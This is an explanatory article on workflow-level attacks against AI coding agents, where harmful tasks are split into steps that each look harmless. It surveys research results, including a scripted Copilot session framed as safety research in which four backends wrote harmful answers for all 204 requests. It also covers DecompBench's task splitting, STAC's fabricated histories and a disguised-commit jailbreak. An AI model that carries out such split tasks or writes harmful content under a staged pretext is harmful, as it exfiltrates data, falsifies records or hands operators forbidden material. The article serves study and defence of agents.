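# Workflow-level attacks on AI coding agents

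## What is a workflow-level attack on a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, editing code and running commands in a loop. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in GitHub Copilot. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) date such agents to about 2024 in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*. The agents followed tools that completed code as a programmer typed (2020–2022) and chat assistants that wrote code on request (2022–2024).

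A workflow-level attack gets a coding agent to do something harmful through several steps that each look acceptable alone. For example, an agent can steal customer data by querying a database, saving the results to a file, compressing the file and uploading it, all of which programmers do routinely.

### One pass of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a user's request. The agent framework, which is the software around the model, places the request inside a longer text called the prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to act, such as running a command. If it responds with a tool call, the framework carries out the action, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message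 with no tool call. One instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an agent asked to fix failing tests. The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on what the previous one returned, without anyone specifying the sequence.

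The model only produces text, and the framework supplies nearly everything else. Codex gives the model standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, the working directory, and a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. It also runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment, but the sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which must enforce their own limits. Claude Code adds project instructions from a file and notes saved from earlier sessions. In one of its permission modes, the user approves every file edit and shell command. In another, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Users can also list commands that need no approval, such as the one that runs the tests.

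Attackers can exploit this arrangement because file contents, error messages and web pages all end up in the same prompt as the user's request. Codex labels each item with a role that shows how much weight it should carry, but *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents still have no reliable separation between data and instructions.

The other is that files on disk can outlast the conversation that produced them. When a conversation grows too long, the framework replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. A new session starts without the old conversation, but the old session's files are still there, and the new prompt may not include the reason they were created.

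### The definition

Call the full record of a session its trajectory, and write its steps as $\tau = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Let $c(a_i) = 1$ when step $a_i$ passes a check that looks at that step alone, and let $V(\tau) = 1$ when the session as a whole violates the policy in force. A workflow-level attack is a trajectory that an attacker brings about and for which

$$c(a_i) = 1 \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and yet} \quad V(\tau) = 1.$$

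In the customer records example, the agent queries the customer table ($a_1$), writes the rows to a file ($a_2$), compresses the file ($a_3$) and uploads the archive to an address outside the company ($a_4$). A check on $a_3$ alone would pass it, because compressing a file is harmless in itself. Even $a_4$ can pass if the check covers the upload command and file name but not where the contents came from. The session breaks the policy that customer records must not leave the company, and that violation depends on $a_1$ and $a_4$ together. Data theft is the largest group in DecompBench, the benchmark from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), with 29 of the 101 handwritten attack templates.

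The same four steps can be a workflow-level attack against one check but not against another. If a company blocks every upload to an unfamiliar address, that rule stops $a_4$ by itself, so the steps are not a workflow-level attack there. The check might be the model's own training to refuse, a guard model (a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe), a permission rule, or a tired person clicking "approve".

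Researchers draw the line in slightly different places. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the attack over requests instead of actions. A user with a harmful intent $h$ splits it into sub-requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ such that

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h, \quad \text{while} \quad q_i \nvDash h \text{ for every } i.$$

The requests accomplish $h$ together, but no single request accomplishes it alone. A request can meet this condition and still look suspicious. For example, a request for every customer's card number steals nothing until the data leaves, but most reviewers would find it suspicious. DecompBench, by Kothamasu and colleagues, requires that no single action complete the harmful task and that no subtask be a harmful instruction when read in isolation.

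*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which every tool call except the last must be harmless, but the last may reveal the attack. In its example, the agent compresses an important document, deletes the original because the archive now holds a copy, and then deletes all archives to free disk space. A per-step check has a fair chance of catching that third step. Under the strict definition, per-step checks miss every workflow-level attack, because an attack that failed the check would not count. Experiments can still show how many harmful tasks an attacker can rewrite to meet the strict definition, and whether agents then carry them out.

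Steps that each pass a check can together break a rule, even without an attacker. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that manages a 5G network and gradually lowers the priority of the capacity reserved for public safety. Each change passes its local check, but the network still misses the required recovery time.

A check that remembers earlier actions can close part of the gap. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a conditional result about a system that records which types of action a session has already used and refuses any action that would complete a listed pair. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types, and the list contains such a pair for each outcome, then no sequence of admitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. This is because the system has already recorded the first action in the pair when the second comes up, so it refuses the second.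 For the customer records, the pair would be "read the customer table" and "upload outside the company". The guarantee doesn't cover outcomes whose pairs are missing from the list, and listing this pair would also block a nightly backup to a cloud provider.

### Two attackers in different positions

The operator, the person who gives the agent its instructions, may be the attacker. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes experiments with GitHub Copilot and assumes that the operator is an ordinary developer using the normal interface. This developer can make requests over many turns, accept or reject the generated files and comment on the results, but cannot alter the model, its system prompt or its safety filters. In the running example, the operator is an employee who wants the customer list and asks for the four steps one at a time. An intruder on a stolen account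 also counts as an operator because, as Li and colleagues point out, the intruder gives the agent instructions in the same way.

An outsider is an attacker who is not the operator and reaches the agent through something it reads. Outsiders usually use prompt injection, which places instructions in that material so that the agent acts on them as if they came from its user. Maloyan and Namiot grade outsiders by reach. The least capable can post an issue or a code comment in a repository, or publish a web page. A more capable one can also publish a tool or extension that developers install, and the most capable can tamper with network traffic as well. None of them can edit the system prompt or intercept what the user types. *CARI* (2026) adds a case in which a component controlled by another team or service returns hostile text as live feedback during legitimate joint work. If the attacker in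 the running example is an outsider, the employee is innocent. She asked for a report on the customer table, and text in a file the agent read caused it to upload the export.

An outsider's attack can include steps the user didn't ask for, such as an upload, and a defender can look for these. When the attacker is the operator, they asked for every step, so the defender can only judge what the requests accomplish together.

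### Neighbouring attacks

A single-prompt jailbreak is one request, usually disguised or distorted, for an output the model should refuse to produce. If it works, the forbidden text appears in one reply, where a filter can in principle find it. Gradual persuasion, such as the Crescendo method that Kumar and Maple cite, steers a chat towards a harmful goal over many turns. The chat still ends in a reply that is objectionable by itself, whereas the upload in the running example is something a colleague might do for good reasons.

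A one-shot prompt injection plants one instruction that makes the agent do something unrelated to its task. In a collection of traces that a language model largely simulated, Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the attacker's goal. This stretch was short for injection, with a median of two messages, compared with ten for split-up requests.

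These categories overlap, and an outsider can also attack in stages. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) studies staged injections against Claude Code and Codex in which the agent keeps doing the user's task while some of its actions advance the attack. Such an attack is delivered by prompt injection, but it is also a workflow-level attack because it is carried out in stages.

### From split questions to split actions

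The idea of decomposition, or splitting a harmful task into innocent parts, is older than coding agents. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) credits a 2023 paper by Glukhov and others with the argument that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety, because some malicious tasks are combinations of benign ones.

Jones and colleagues tested the argument by pairing two models. A strong model that refuses harmful requests did the difficult, harmless part of a job, and a weaker model that refuses less often did the easy, harmful part. To produce code with a deliberate security hole, for example, the strong model wrote a sound program and the weak one edited the hole in. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of tasks, while neither did better than about 3% alone. That was the widest gap in the experiment on vulnerable code.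 Mistral 7B, a more compliant weak model, succeeded on 24% alone and 50% with help. These are 2024 models, and GPT-4 judged the results. The attack also doesn't quite meet the strict definition above, because one of the subtasks is openly malicious and the attacker gets it done by giving it to a model that will comply.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, gave decomposition attacks their name and kept every question to the victim model innocuous on its face. The attacker's own model breaks a forbidden question into sub-questions, collects the victim's answers and works out the forbidden answer from them. Since the victim never produces a forbidden output, counting forbidden outputs measures nothing here. The paper measures the attacker's gain in knowledge instead. If the attacker's model gives the correct answer probability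 $p$ beforehand and $p'$ afterwards, the leakage is

$$p' \log \frac{p'}{p}.$$

The factor in front gives trivial gains little weight. With natural logarithms, a ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 1.98, while one from 0.001 to 0.009 scores about 0.02. On hazardous biology questions, with a small Llama model as the attacker, average leakage was 0.59 for decomposition and 0.28 for PAIR, an automated jailbreak. Decomposition also triggered the safety filter less often. With a Mistral model and chemistry questions, however, the difference was too small to be statistically clear.

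Without tools, the attacker has to put the pieces together. When an agent writes rows to a file, compresses the file and uploads the archive, each step uses the output of the last, so the pieces are assembled in the workspace. Li and colleagues built chains of two to six tool calls and ran each chain in its environment to check that it worked. They also stress that tool calls, unlike text, may have irreversible results, such as a deleted document. Kothamasu and colleagues clear the conversation between subtasks, to imitate an attacker with several accounts. The agent then can't see earlier requests that might make it suspicious, but the changed files remain, so the task can continue. Both papers cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers split their work into small tasks for Claude Code.

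### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Two numbers recur in this research. The refusal rate is the share of tasks the agent explicitly declines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as each study defines it. The two need not add up to 100%. If an agent refuses 10 tasks out of 100, completes 50 and fails at the other 40, its refusal rate is 10% and the attack success rate is 50%. An agent with a low refusal rate may therefore be dangerous, or it may just attempt the tasks and fail.

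Reported attack success rates depend on how each paper defines success. In DecompBench, an attack succeeds only if the environment passes every checkpoint, such as a certain row being in the database. If the agent refuses one subtask, the whole task counts as refused, so splitting a task into nine pieces gives the agent nine chances to refuse instead of one. Kumar and Maple count a success only when two expert evaluators find the output specific, actionable and responsive to the request, and they score partial answers as failures. Hammurabi's Code, one of the collections of harmful programming requests they drew from, originally scored any non-refusal as harmful, so it would count a useless script as a successful attack while Kumar and Maple would not. In *CARI*, success depends only on whether the victim agent completed the tool-level behaviour that the attacker wanted.

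Before scoring starts, Li and colleagues write every step but the last into the conversation history. The attacker then has up to three turns to obtain the final step. Their success rate therefore describes an agent whose history already shows it cooperating, even though it did not agree to the earlier steps during the test.

The number of attempts can mislead in the same way. *Blocking at the Boundary* warns against reading its yields as attack success rates. Every one of the 320 harmless sessions per agent yielded at least one positive attack candidate, but the researchers scheduled 837 candidates against Claude Code and 1,016 against Codex, roughly three per session, and the number of attempts varied between passes.

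## What happened when refused requests were spread over a Copilot session?

In experiments published in July 2026, Kumar and Maple of the Alan Turing Institute put each of 204 harmful requests to GitHub Copilot in four ways. Copilot gave a usable answer about 1% of the time in three of them, but every time in the fourth, which was a scripted session of ordinary-looking programming work.

### The requests and the four conditions

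The requests came from three public collections. Hammurabi's Code, a set of harmful programming requests, supplied 78. AdvBench and HarmBench, which cover harm more generally, supplied the other 126. The Next Web's *Researchers broke GitHub Copilot’s safety by hiding harm in a workflow* mentions two requests unrelated to software, one for a way to fool a breathalyser and one for a guide to smuggling cash out of the United States.

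Copilot can run on different language models, or backends. Kumar and Maple used four: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google. With 204 requests and four backends, each condition had 816 request-backend pairs. The researchers kept the requests, backends, editor and settings the same throughout and changed only the form of the interaction:

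- **Direct chat.** The operator pastes the request into the chat window as it stands.
- **Data file.** The operator asks the agent to read the request from a CSV file, which is a plain-text table, and answer it.
- **Single code fix.** The operator asks the agent, in one step, to fix some code by adding an example that consists of the harmful request and an answer to it.
- **Full workflow.** The operator works with the agent over several turns and asks for the harmful examples only near the end.

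The data-file condition tests whether moving the request out of the chat is enough to avoid a refusal, and the code-fix condition tests whether asking for the answer as code is enough.

### The scripted session

In the full workflow, the operator presents the job as AI safety research. According to Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code*, the agent has to build a pipeline (a chain of scripts) that measures how often jailbreak prompts succeed against another model, Llama 3.1-8B, and then raise that rate. Safety researchers also measure how easily models can be jailbroken, so the job can look legitimate.

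Kumar and Maple divide the session into four stages. In the first two, which take about four exchanges, the agent reads code, runs scripts, fixes errors and reports the score. Neither stage requires harmful content.

In Stage 3, the operator says the score is low and asks the agent to improve the pipeline by adding "teaching shots", which are question-and-answer pairs meant to show Llama how to respond. The pairs added at this stage are harmless, and adding them becomes a routine editing task.

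In Stage 4 the operator asks for more pairs, this time with questions from the three collections. The agent writes the harmful questions into the pipeline and composes the answers itself, without the operator supplying any.

The first harmful answers appeared after about six exchanges. The operator then asked for another small batch, said that the score had improved, and repeated this until the agent had covered all the requests. Larger batches were less reliable because they tended to produce incomplete or badly formatted output. The six exchanges therefore produced only the first batch of the 204 answers. Fewer may be enough, since Kumar and Maple did not look for the shortest session that works.

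### Which model the study tests

Copilot's backend model, for example Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes the harmful answers while preparing examples for Llama 3.1-8B, the target named in the pipeline. The results therefore don't measure Llama's behavior. Once the agent saves an answer to a file, the operator has the harmful text, whether or not Llama would imitate it.

The operator follows a fixed script that includes the remarks about a low or improving score. Those remarks don't depend on Llama's score or anything else the pipeline measured.

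This experiment therefore has two attack success rates, which are easy to confuse. The first describes Llama, and improving it is the pretext given to the agent. The second is the study's result, the share of the 816 pairs for which the backend wrote a usable harmful answer.

### The results

| Condition | Hammurabi's Code | AdvBench and HarmBench | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct chat | 8 of 312 | 0 of 504 | 8 of 816 |
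| Data file | 8 of 312 | 0 of 504 | 8 of 816 |
| Single code fix | 8 of 312 | 0 of 504 | 8 of 816 |
| Full workflow | 312 of 312 | 504 of 504 | 816 of 816 |

All the successes in the three simple conditions were programming requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered four of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered two, and the two Claude models answered one each. These counts were the same in all three conditions, so moving the request into a file or a code edit did not help the attacker. In some refusals in the code-fix condition, the model said it could not modify the code to generate harmful responses.

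No session in the full workflow ended in a refusal. Every request went to every backend in every condition, so each request-backend pair can be compared across conditions. Between any one of the simple conditions and the full workflow, 808 pairs changed from failure to success and none changed from success to failure.

This change is much larger than small differences in wording would be expected to cause, and it went in the same direction for both providers. A near-perfect record of refusing these requests in chat did not predict what the agent would write into a file.

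### The rubric and the raters

Kumar and Maple counted an answer as a success only if it was specific, actionable and responsive. Refusals, safe alternatives, general educational discussion and replies that only gave warnings all counted as failures. A file of vague or empty answers would have scored zero.

Kumar and Maple first checked the workflow responses themselves and judged all of them harmful. Two expert evaluators then labelled the 816 responses independently. The researchers replaced the backends' names with Model A to Model D so that an evaluator's opinion of Claude or Gemini could not affect the verdict. Both evaluators marked every response as successful.

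Complete agreement sounds like the best possible outcome, but it makes the usual measure of agreement impossible to calculate. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that raters reach with the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If both raters use only one label, then $p_o = p_e = 1$ and the formula gives $0/0$. Kumar and Maple therefore report only the raw agreement.

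The evaluators judged every item a success, so their labels can't show how reliably they would have rejected a poor answer. Kumar and Maple could have tested this by mixing in some deliberately vague or incomplete answers in the same file format. I still expect most of the 816 verdicts to hold up, because the difference between a refusal and a detailed answer is usually obvious, though the verdicts on a few borderline answers might not.

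The rubric also applies only to the text, so a specific and responsive answer can count as a success even if it is wrong. A success does not mean that anyone followed the instructions or ran the code to see if it worked.

### What the comparison rules out

The data-file and code-fix conditions rule out two simple explanations. Copilot did not comply merely because the request was in a file, and it did not comply merely because the answer was to be part of some code. Kumar and Maple conclude that the multi-turn workflow causes the failure. That is a fair conclusion about the workflow as a whole, but the workflow combines several ingredients:

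- a history of successful work on the same code
- the operator's complaint about a low score
- harmless examples that come before the harmful ones
- the story that the work is a safety evaluation
- in later batches, harmful answers that the agent has already written

The researchers did not remove these one at a time, so nobody knows which of them matter. The operator could rerun the session without mentioning a score, or make the Stage 4 request after several exchanges of unrelated programming. The most useful control might be to tell the same story over the same number of turns in a plain chat, without files or code execution. If the backends still complied, the cause would be gradual persuasion, which already works on chatbots, and the coding tools would add little. If the backends refused, the tools and files would be part of the cause.

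The choice of requests may also have widened the gap between the conditions. The operator tells the agent that it is working on a jailbreak benchmark, and the harmful questions do come from well-known benchmarks. Recognising them could make a backend model more likely to accept the operator's claim, an advantage that an attacker with a new question would not have. The refusal rate in direct chat could also have been higher if developers trained their models on these benchmarks or similar ones. Neither effect has direct support in the data, but a test with unpublished requests would settle whether they occurred.

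In a strict workflow-level attack, every step must pass a check that looks at that step alone. The code-fix condition gives the backend something close to the Stage 4 request without the session that leads up to it, and the backend failed to give a usable answer in 808 of 816 cases. If the check is whether the backend will do the step in isolation, the last step fails. The attack then fits the looser definition that Li and colleagues use, in which the last step may reveal the harm.

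The early stages look harmless on their own, as The Next Web writes of every step, but by the end of Stage 4 the file contains a harmful question next to its answer. A person or a filter could flag that file without seeing the earlier turns. Kumar and Maple therefore propose inspecting the files an agent writes as well as monitoring whole sessions. The attack works against a check that reads only the chat, and against a backend whose response to the last request depends on the earlier turns.

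### How much 816 out of 816 proves

A perfect score does not mean that the true refusal rate is zero. Suppose that the agent refuses each request with probability $r$ and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no refusals in $n$ trials is then $(1-r)^n$. The largest $r$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 816$ this gives about 0.37%. On that reading, the backends would refuse at most about one request in 270.

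The trials were not independent, however. Each of the 204 requests appears four times, once per backend. The agent also wrote its answers in batches, and one session could include several batches. By the time the operator asked for a later batch, the agent had already written harmful answers in that session, so it was probably more likely to comply than an agent starting a new session. The first batch in a session is therefore the best test of whether the agent will start writing harmful answers, and there were far fewer first batches than answers.

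The bound depends heavily on what counts as one independent trial. The table's batch size of ten is only an illustration, and its last row is deliberately extreme.

| One independent trial is | Number of trials | Upper bound on the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| each request with each backend | 816 | 0.37% |
| each request, if all four backends always react alike | 204 | 1.5% |
| each batch of ten, if a batch succeeds or fails as a whole | 82 | 3.6% |
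| each backend, if a single session decides everything | 4 | 53% |

The true figure probably lies somewhere between the extremes, but the table doesn't cast doubt on the difference between the conditions. If the workflow had no effect and each backend had the same 1% chance of complying as in direct chat, the probability of compliance in all of even four independent trials would be about one in 100 million. The workflow clearly changed what the backends did, but the data are much less informative about whether they would refuse one such session in a thousand or one in ten.

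These bounds all apply to the same script in the same product. An operator who improvises or explains the task badly might get more refusals.

### How far the result extends

Kumar and Maple tested one product, Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, with four models from two providers. They did not test models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen. Models from the same developer are also likely to share much of their safety training, so these four probably vary less than models from four different developers would.

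Kumar and Maple say the result may not carry over to other coding agents, standalone chat or direct API access, and they name Cursor, Cline and Windsurf as products to test next. They are more cautious than The Next Web, which states that nothing about the method is specific to Copilot. Copilot adds its own system prompt and safety filters, which the researchers could neither see nor control. Running the same models in another agent framework would show how much of the failure comes from the models and how much from Copilot.

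In this study, the agent wrote down how to do something forbidden, but it did not steal records, delete backups or attack another machine. The results don't show whether an agent that writes a harmful answer into a list of examples would also carry out a harmful action or refuse.

### A similar attack in a single prompt

Kumar and Maple describe CodeJailbreaker, which Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Smoke and Mirrors*, as the closest earlier attack to theirs. The attacker gives the model a harmless instruction to update some code, along with a commit message (a programmer's note explaining a code change) that describes the malicious function the update should add. The attacker sends everything at once, so the model has no earlier session to consider.

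Ouyang and colleagues tested this on seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 182 requests to write malicious code from a description, the models did not refuse 79.12% of the disguised prompts on average, compared with 49.37% of the undisguised ones.

Some of those responses were useless to an attacker. One supposed Trojan horse only opened a calculator or a text editor, and one spyware function contained only a placeholder comment. The researchers therefore also measured how often the code matched the malicious request. The average was 64.76% for disguised prompts and 42.62% for open ones. DeepSeek-V3, one of the seven models tested, also labelled the responses. In a sample of 91 responses, it agreed with human reviewers 94.51% of the time on whether the code matched the request.

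The disguise did not help with every model. When the attacker used it on CodeLlama-13B, the share of responses with matching malicious code fell from 31.32% to 19.23%.

The difference between 64.76% and Kumar and Maple's 100% does not show that several turns work better than one, because the requests and judges differed and the models were a year or more apart. The baselines also differed widely. The older models produced matching malicious code for over 40% of open requests, while the four Copilot backends gave usable answers to about 1%.

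Kumar and Maple's three simple conditions show that the four backends resist a plain request inside a file or a code edit, but none of them uses a carefully disguised single prompt. A fair comparison would run the CodeJailbreaker prompts on the same backends. If those prompts also succeeded almost every time, an attacker would have little reason to take the longer route of spreading the request over a session.

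In the older study's second test, which had 36 tasks, the prompt already included the first line of the function, and the model had to complete the rest. Averaged over the seven models, 75% of open requests and 92% of disguised ones were not refused, and both figures are higher than in the first test. The existing code may have contributed to the increase, but the tasks were also different. It would be worth testing whether models refuse less often when a program is already partly written.

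Kumar and Maple point out that a filter scanning commit messages for malicious descriptions could catch CodeJailbreaker, but it would have nothing to scan in their workflow, where the harmful questions arrive as benchmark records.

### Replies and replication

Kumar and Maple informed the affected providers of their findings. The Next Web reports that they also contacted GitHub, Anthropic and Google for comment, but neither it nor Help Net Security includes a reply. No public response from any of the three companies is known, and no independent team is known to have repeated the experiment.

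The rules of GitHub's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, give some idea of how GitHub classes such problems, although they are not a reply to the study. GitHub refers reports about the Copilot Chat extension in Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, which maintains it, and excludes chats that have nothing to do with programming. Most eligible cases involve crossing a security boundary, such as reading another customer's data. In Kumar and Maple's sessions, the operator obtains text in their own workspace and crosses no such boundary.

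Copilot Chat has a safety filter that, according to GitHub's documentation, scans prompts and responses and blocks harmful content before the user sees it. The description does not mention files that the agent writes. These files also start as model output, so the filter may cover them, but if it did here, it did not stop the harmful answers.

Kumar and Maple withhold their exact prompts and the harmful outputs to prevent misuse, so another team repeating the study would have to write its own script from the general description. Copilot also keeps changing. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* reported in November 2026 that GitHub was removing ten models from Copilot by 18 December. If the tested backends are among them, or if GitHub has since changed its filters, the original conditions no longer exist.

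This makes a failed replication hard to interpret, because the cause could be the new script, a new filter or a safer model. A successful one would be more informative, because if another team got similar results with its own script and newer backends, the effect could not depend on Kumar and Maple's wording or on a weakness the providers have since fixed.

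## Does splitting a harmful task work on other agents?

Kumar and Maple obtained forbidden text from one product. Four benchmarks have tested whether splitting requests also gets agents to take harmful actions, such as falsifying records or deleting files. Splitting requests worked on every model tested, though much better on some than on others.

DecompBench, by Kothamasu and colleagues, provides the clearest comparison. Six of its seven agents refused about nine in ten harmful tasks when given each task whole. When a language model had split the same tasks into smaller requests, those six agents refused at most one task in six and completed between 43% and 68%.

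### How DecompBench builds its tasks

A harmful task written for another purpose may not split cleanly, because one of the pieces may still reveal the harm. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore designed their tasks to be splittable. They began with a catalogue of 335 single actions that an agent can take in a simulated company network, such as querying a database or posting a chat message. They then drew 101 attack templates by hand as directed acyclic graphs. Each node is a step, and an arrow from one step to another means that the second needs the first's output. The arrows never form a loop, so the steps can always run in some order. For the theft of customer records, the arrows would lead from the query to the export, then to the compression, and then to the upload.

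A program filled each node in a template with a suitable action from the catalogue and added a conversion step wherever one action's output didn't fit the next one's input. Some nodes were optional and several actions could fill the same node, so one template could produce many graphs. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected implausible graphs. GPT-4o turned the rest into short written tasks that stated the goal but not the steps, and the researchers checked the tasks by hand.

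This produced 253 tasks in eight categories, with audit tampering and financial crime making up nearly half of the tasks. Tasks involve an average of 2.6 services, such as a database, a GitLab code server or a file store. Only five of the 101 templates attack code or the software supply chain, so the benchmark mostly tests what an agent will do to a company's other systems.

GPT-4o splits each written task into new steps for the agent, instead of reusing the steps of the graph, because a neutral action can become harmful once it has a target. For example, "insert rows" becomes harmful when the row is backdated and goes into an audit log. Like a real attacker, GPT-4o sees the task and a description of the environment but not the graph.

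The splitting uses two techniques from *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). One stores a revealing value in a file so that later requests can refer to the file instead. The other hides a harmful operation in an ordinary-looking file that a later request activates. Each task was split into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six, and guard models labelled about 97% of the 1,522 subtasks as benign.

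### What the seven agents did

The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. Each agent received every task once as a single prompt and once as a series of subtasks, with a new conversation for each subtask.

| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
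| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The figures for GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B are averages over three runs, while the other models had one run each. With 253 tasks, a success rate near 50% from a single run has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The gaps between whole and split tasks are much larger than that for every agent except Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose 16-point rise still exceeds the variation between its runs. Refusals fell in all eight categories for all seven agents.

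A single refused subtask makes the whole task count as refused, so the refusal rate per subtask is much lower than the rate per task. If each of six subtasks had the same independent chance of being refused, GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6% per task would correspond to about 3% per subtask, because $1 - 0.97^6 \approx 0.167$. GLM-5.3's rate would be about 1% per subtask.

The experiment measures whether GPT-4o can write subtasks that look innocent by themselves. The new conversations gave the agents little chance to connect the steps, so the refusal rates aren't evidence that they failed to do so. An agent would have more context if an employee typed all six requests into one session.

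### Splitting also makes the tasks easier

The fall in refusals may not explain the whole rise in success, because splitting a task also gives the agent a plan. The agent receives the subtasks one at a time, in a workable order, instead of having to work out the steps itself.

The published figures allow a rough separation of the two effects. No DecompBench task both succeeds and draws a refusal. If $R$ is the refusal rate and $s$ is the share of unrefused tasks that the agent completes, then

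$$\text{attack success rate} = (1 - R) \times s.$$

Qwen3-Coder-30B is the most useful case because it refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks. Of the tasks it did not refuse, it completed about 21% of the whole ones and about 33% of the split ones. Splitting raised its overall success rate from 15.7% to 32.0%. The change in refusals alone would have raised it to about 20%, so roughly three-quarters of the gain came from better execution, assuming the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest.

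The stronger agents, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused all but 43 of the whole tasks between them. They completed none of those 43, but completed half or more of the split tasks they did not refuse. This only weakly suggests that planning help mattered for the stronger models too, because the 43 tasks may be unrepresentative. A simple test would be to put all the subtasks into one prompt, so that the agent has the plan but also sees the whole attack.

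The attack on the strong agents still depends on the fall in refusals, since an agent that refuses 96% of tasks can complete at most 4%. The planning effect matters more to anyone using the success rates to measure how much safety training failed.

As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues ran the whole tasks on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B modified to stop it refusing. It completed none of the tasks, even though it never refused, and it passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints, the conditions an attack must meet to succeed. A compliant but weak model therefore can't replace a capable agent on the whole tasks.

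The researchers did not run this model on the split tasks. A weak model may be able to complete six short requests even when it cannot complete the whole task. If the modified Llama completed many of the split tasks, an attacker could use only the weak model and would not have to get past a stronger agent's refusals. If it completed almost none, the result would confirm that attackers gain something from the stronger agents.

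### Why split tasks still fail

Refusals account for only 2.8% to 32.1% of the split tasks that did not fully succeed, depending on the agent. Kothamasu and colleagues classify the rest as capability failures, in which the agent tried the task but failed. For four of the seven agents, the most common cause was incorrect use of a service, such as a malformed command. In one case, GPT-5-mini misread a colleague's reply and passed the wrong value to every later step. In another, it forged records but copied existing identifiers into them, which made the forgery obvious.

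An attempt that fails late can still do damage. In 57% of 198 failed GPT-5-mini attempts, the first error came in the last third of the subtasks. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 42.7% of the split tasks but passed 61.9% of their checkpoints. The checkpoint figure may overstate the damage, because Opus 5 refused 96.4% of the whole tasks and still passed 13.7% of their checkpoints. Some checkpoints must therefore pass even when the agent refuses, either because the condition already holds or because the agent acts before it stops.

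Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, smaller models from the same families. After reading trajectories, the researchers attributed this to overthinking. Refusals explain part of the gap. Opus 5 refused 37 of the 253 split tasks, completed 108, and did neither on the other 108. Those 108 are 43% of its tasks, compared with 26% for Haiku 4.5.

Some of those 108 "capability failures" may not reflect a lack of capability. The category covers every outcome that is neither a full success nor an explicit refusal, so an agent that quietly did a safer version of the request would count. One of the eight listed causes, "cover story failure", applies when the agent performs the right action but its wording or metadata reveals the harmful purpose. An agent might do this out of clumsiness or caution, and both count the same in the score. A reviewer could check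 the 108 trajectories for signs that the agent suspected something.

### GPT-4o's three jobs in DecompBench

GPT-4o wrote the tasks and their checkpoints, split the tasks, and judged some of the results. It could therefore favour its own work, for instance by accepting a forged document written in a style it would have used.

Judging errors can't explain the main result. Fixed rules decide 74.9% of the checkpoints, and GPT-4o helps decide the other 259, or about one per task. In a sample of 150 of these, GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers 91.3% of the time. At that rate, the two would disagree on about 22 of the 259 verdicts, and if each of those decided a different task, the success rate would change by at most nine points. For six of the agents, the success rate was at least 40 points higher on split tasks than on whole tasks.

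GPT-4o's role as the splitter matters more, because a person or a newer model might split the tasks better than a 2024 model working from one fixed set of instructions. The success rates are therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

### STAC starts with an invented history

STAC, a method of chaining tool calls by Li, He and colleagues, still uses a conversation but fabricates most of it. GPT-4.1 plans a chain of two to six tool calls and repairs any that fail in the test environment. Qwen3-32B writes harmless-looking user messages that would lead to each call except the last, which is the harmful one. GPT-4.1 then tries to persuade the agent to make that last call.

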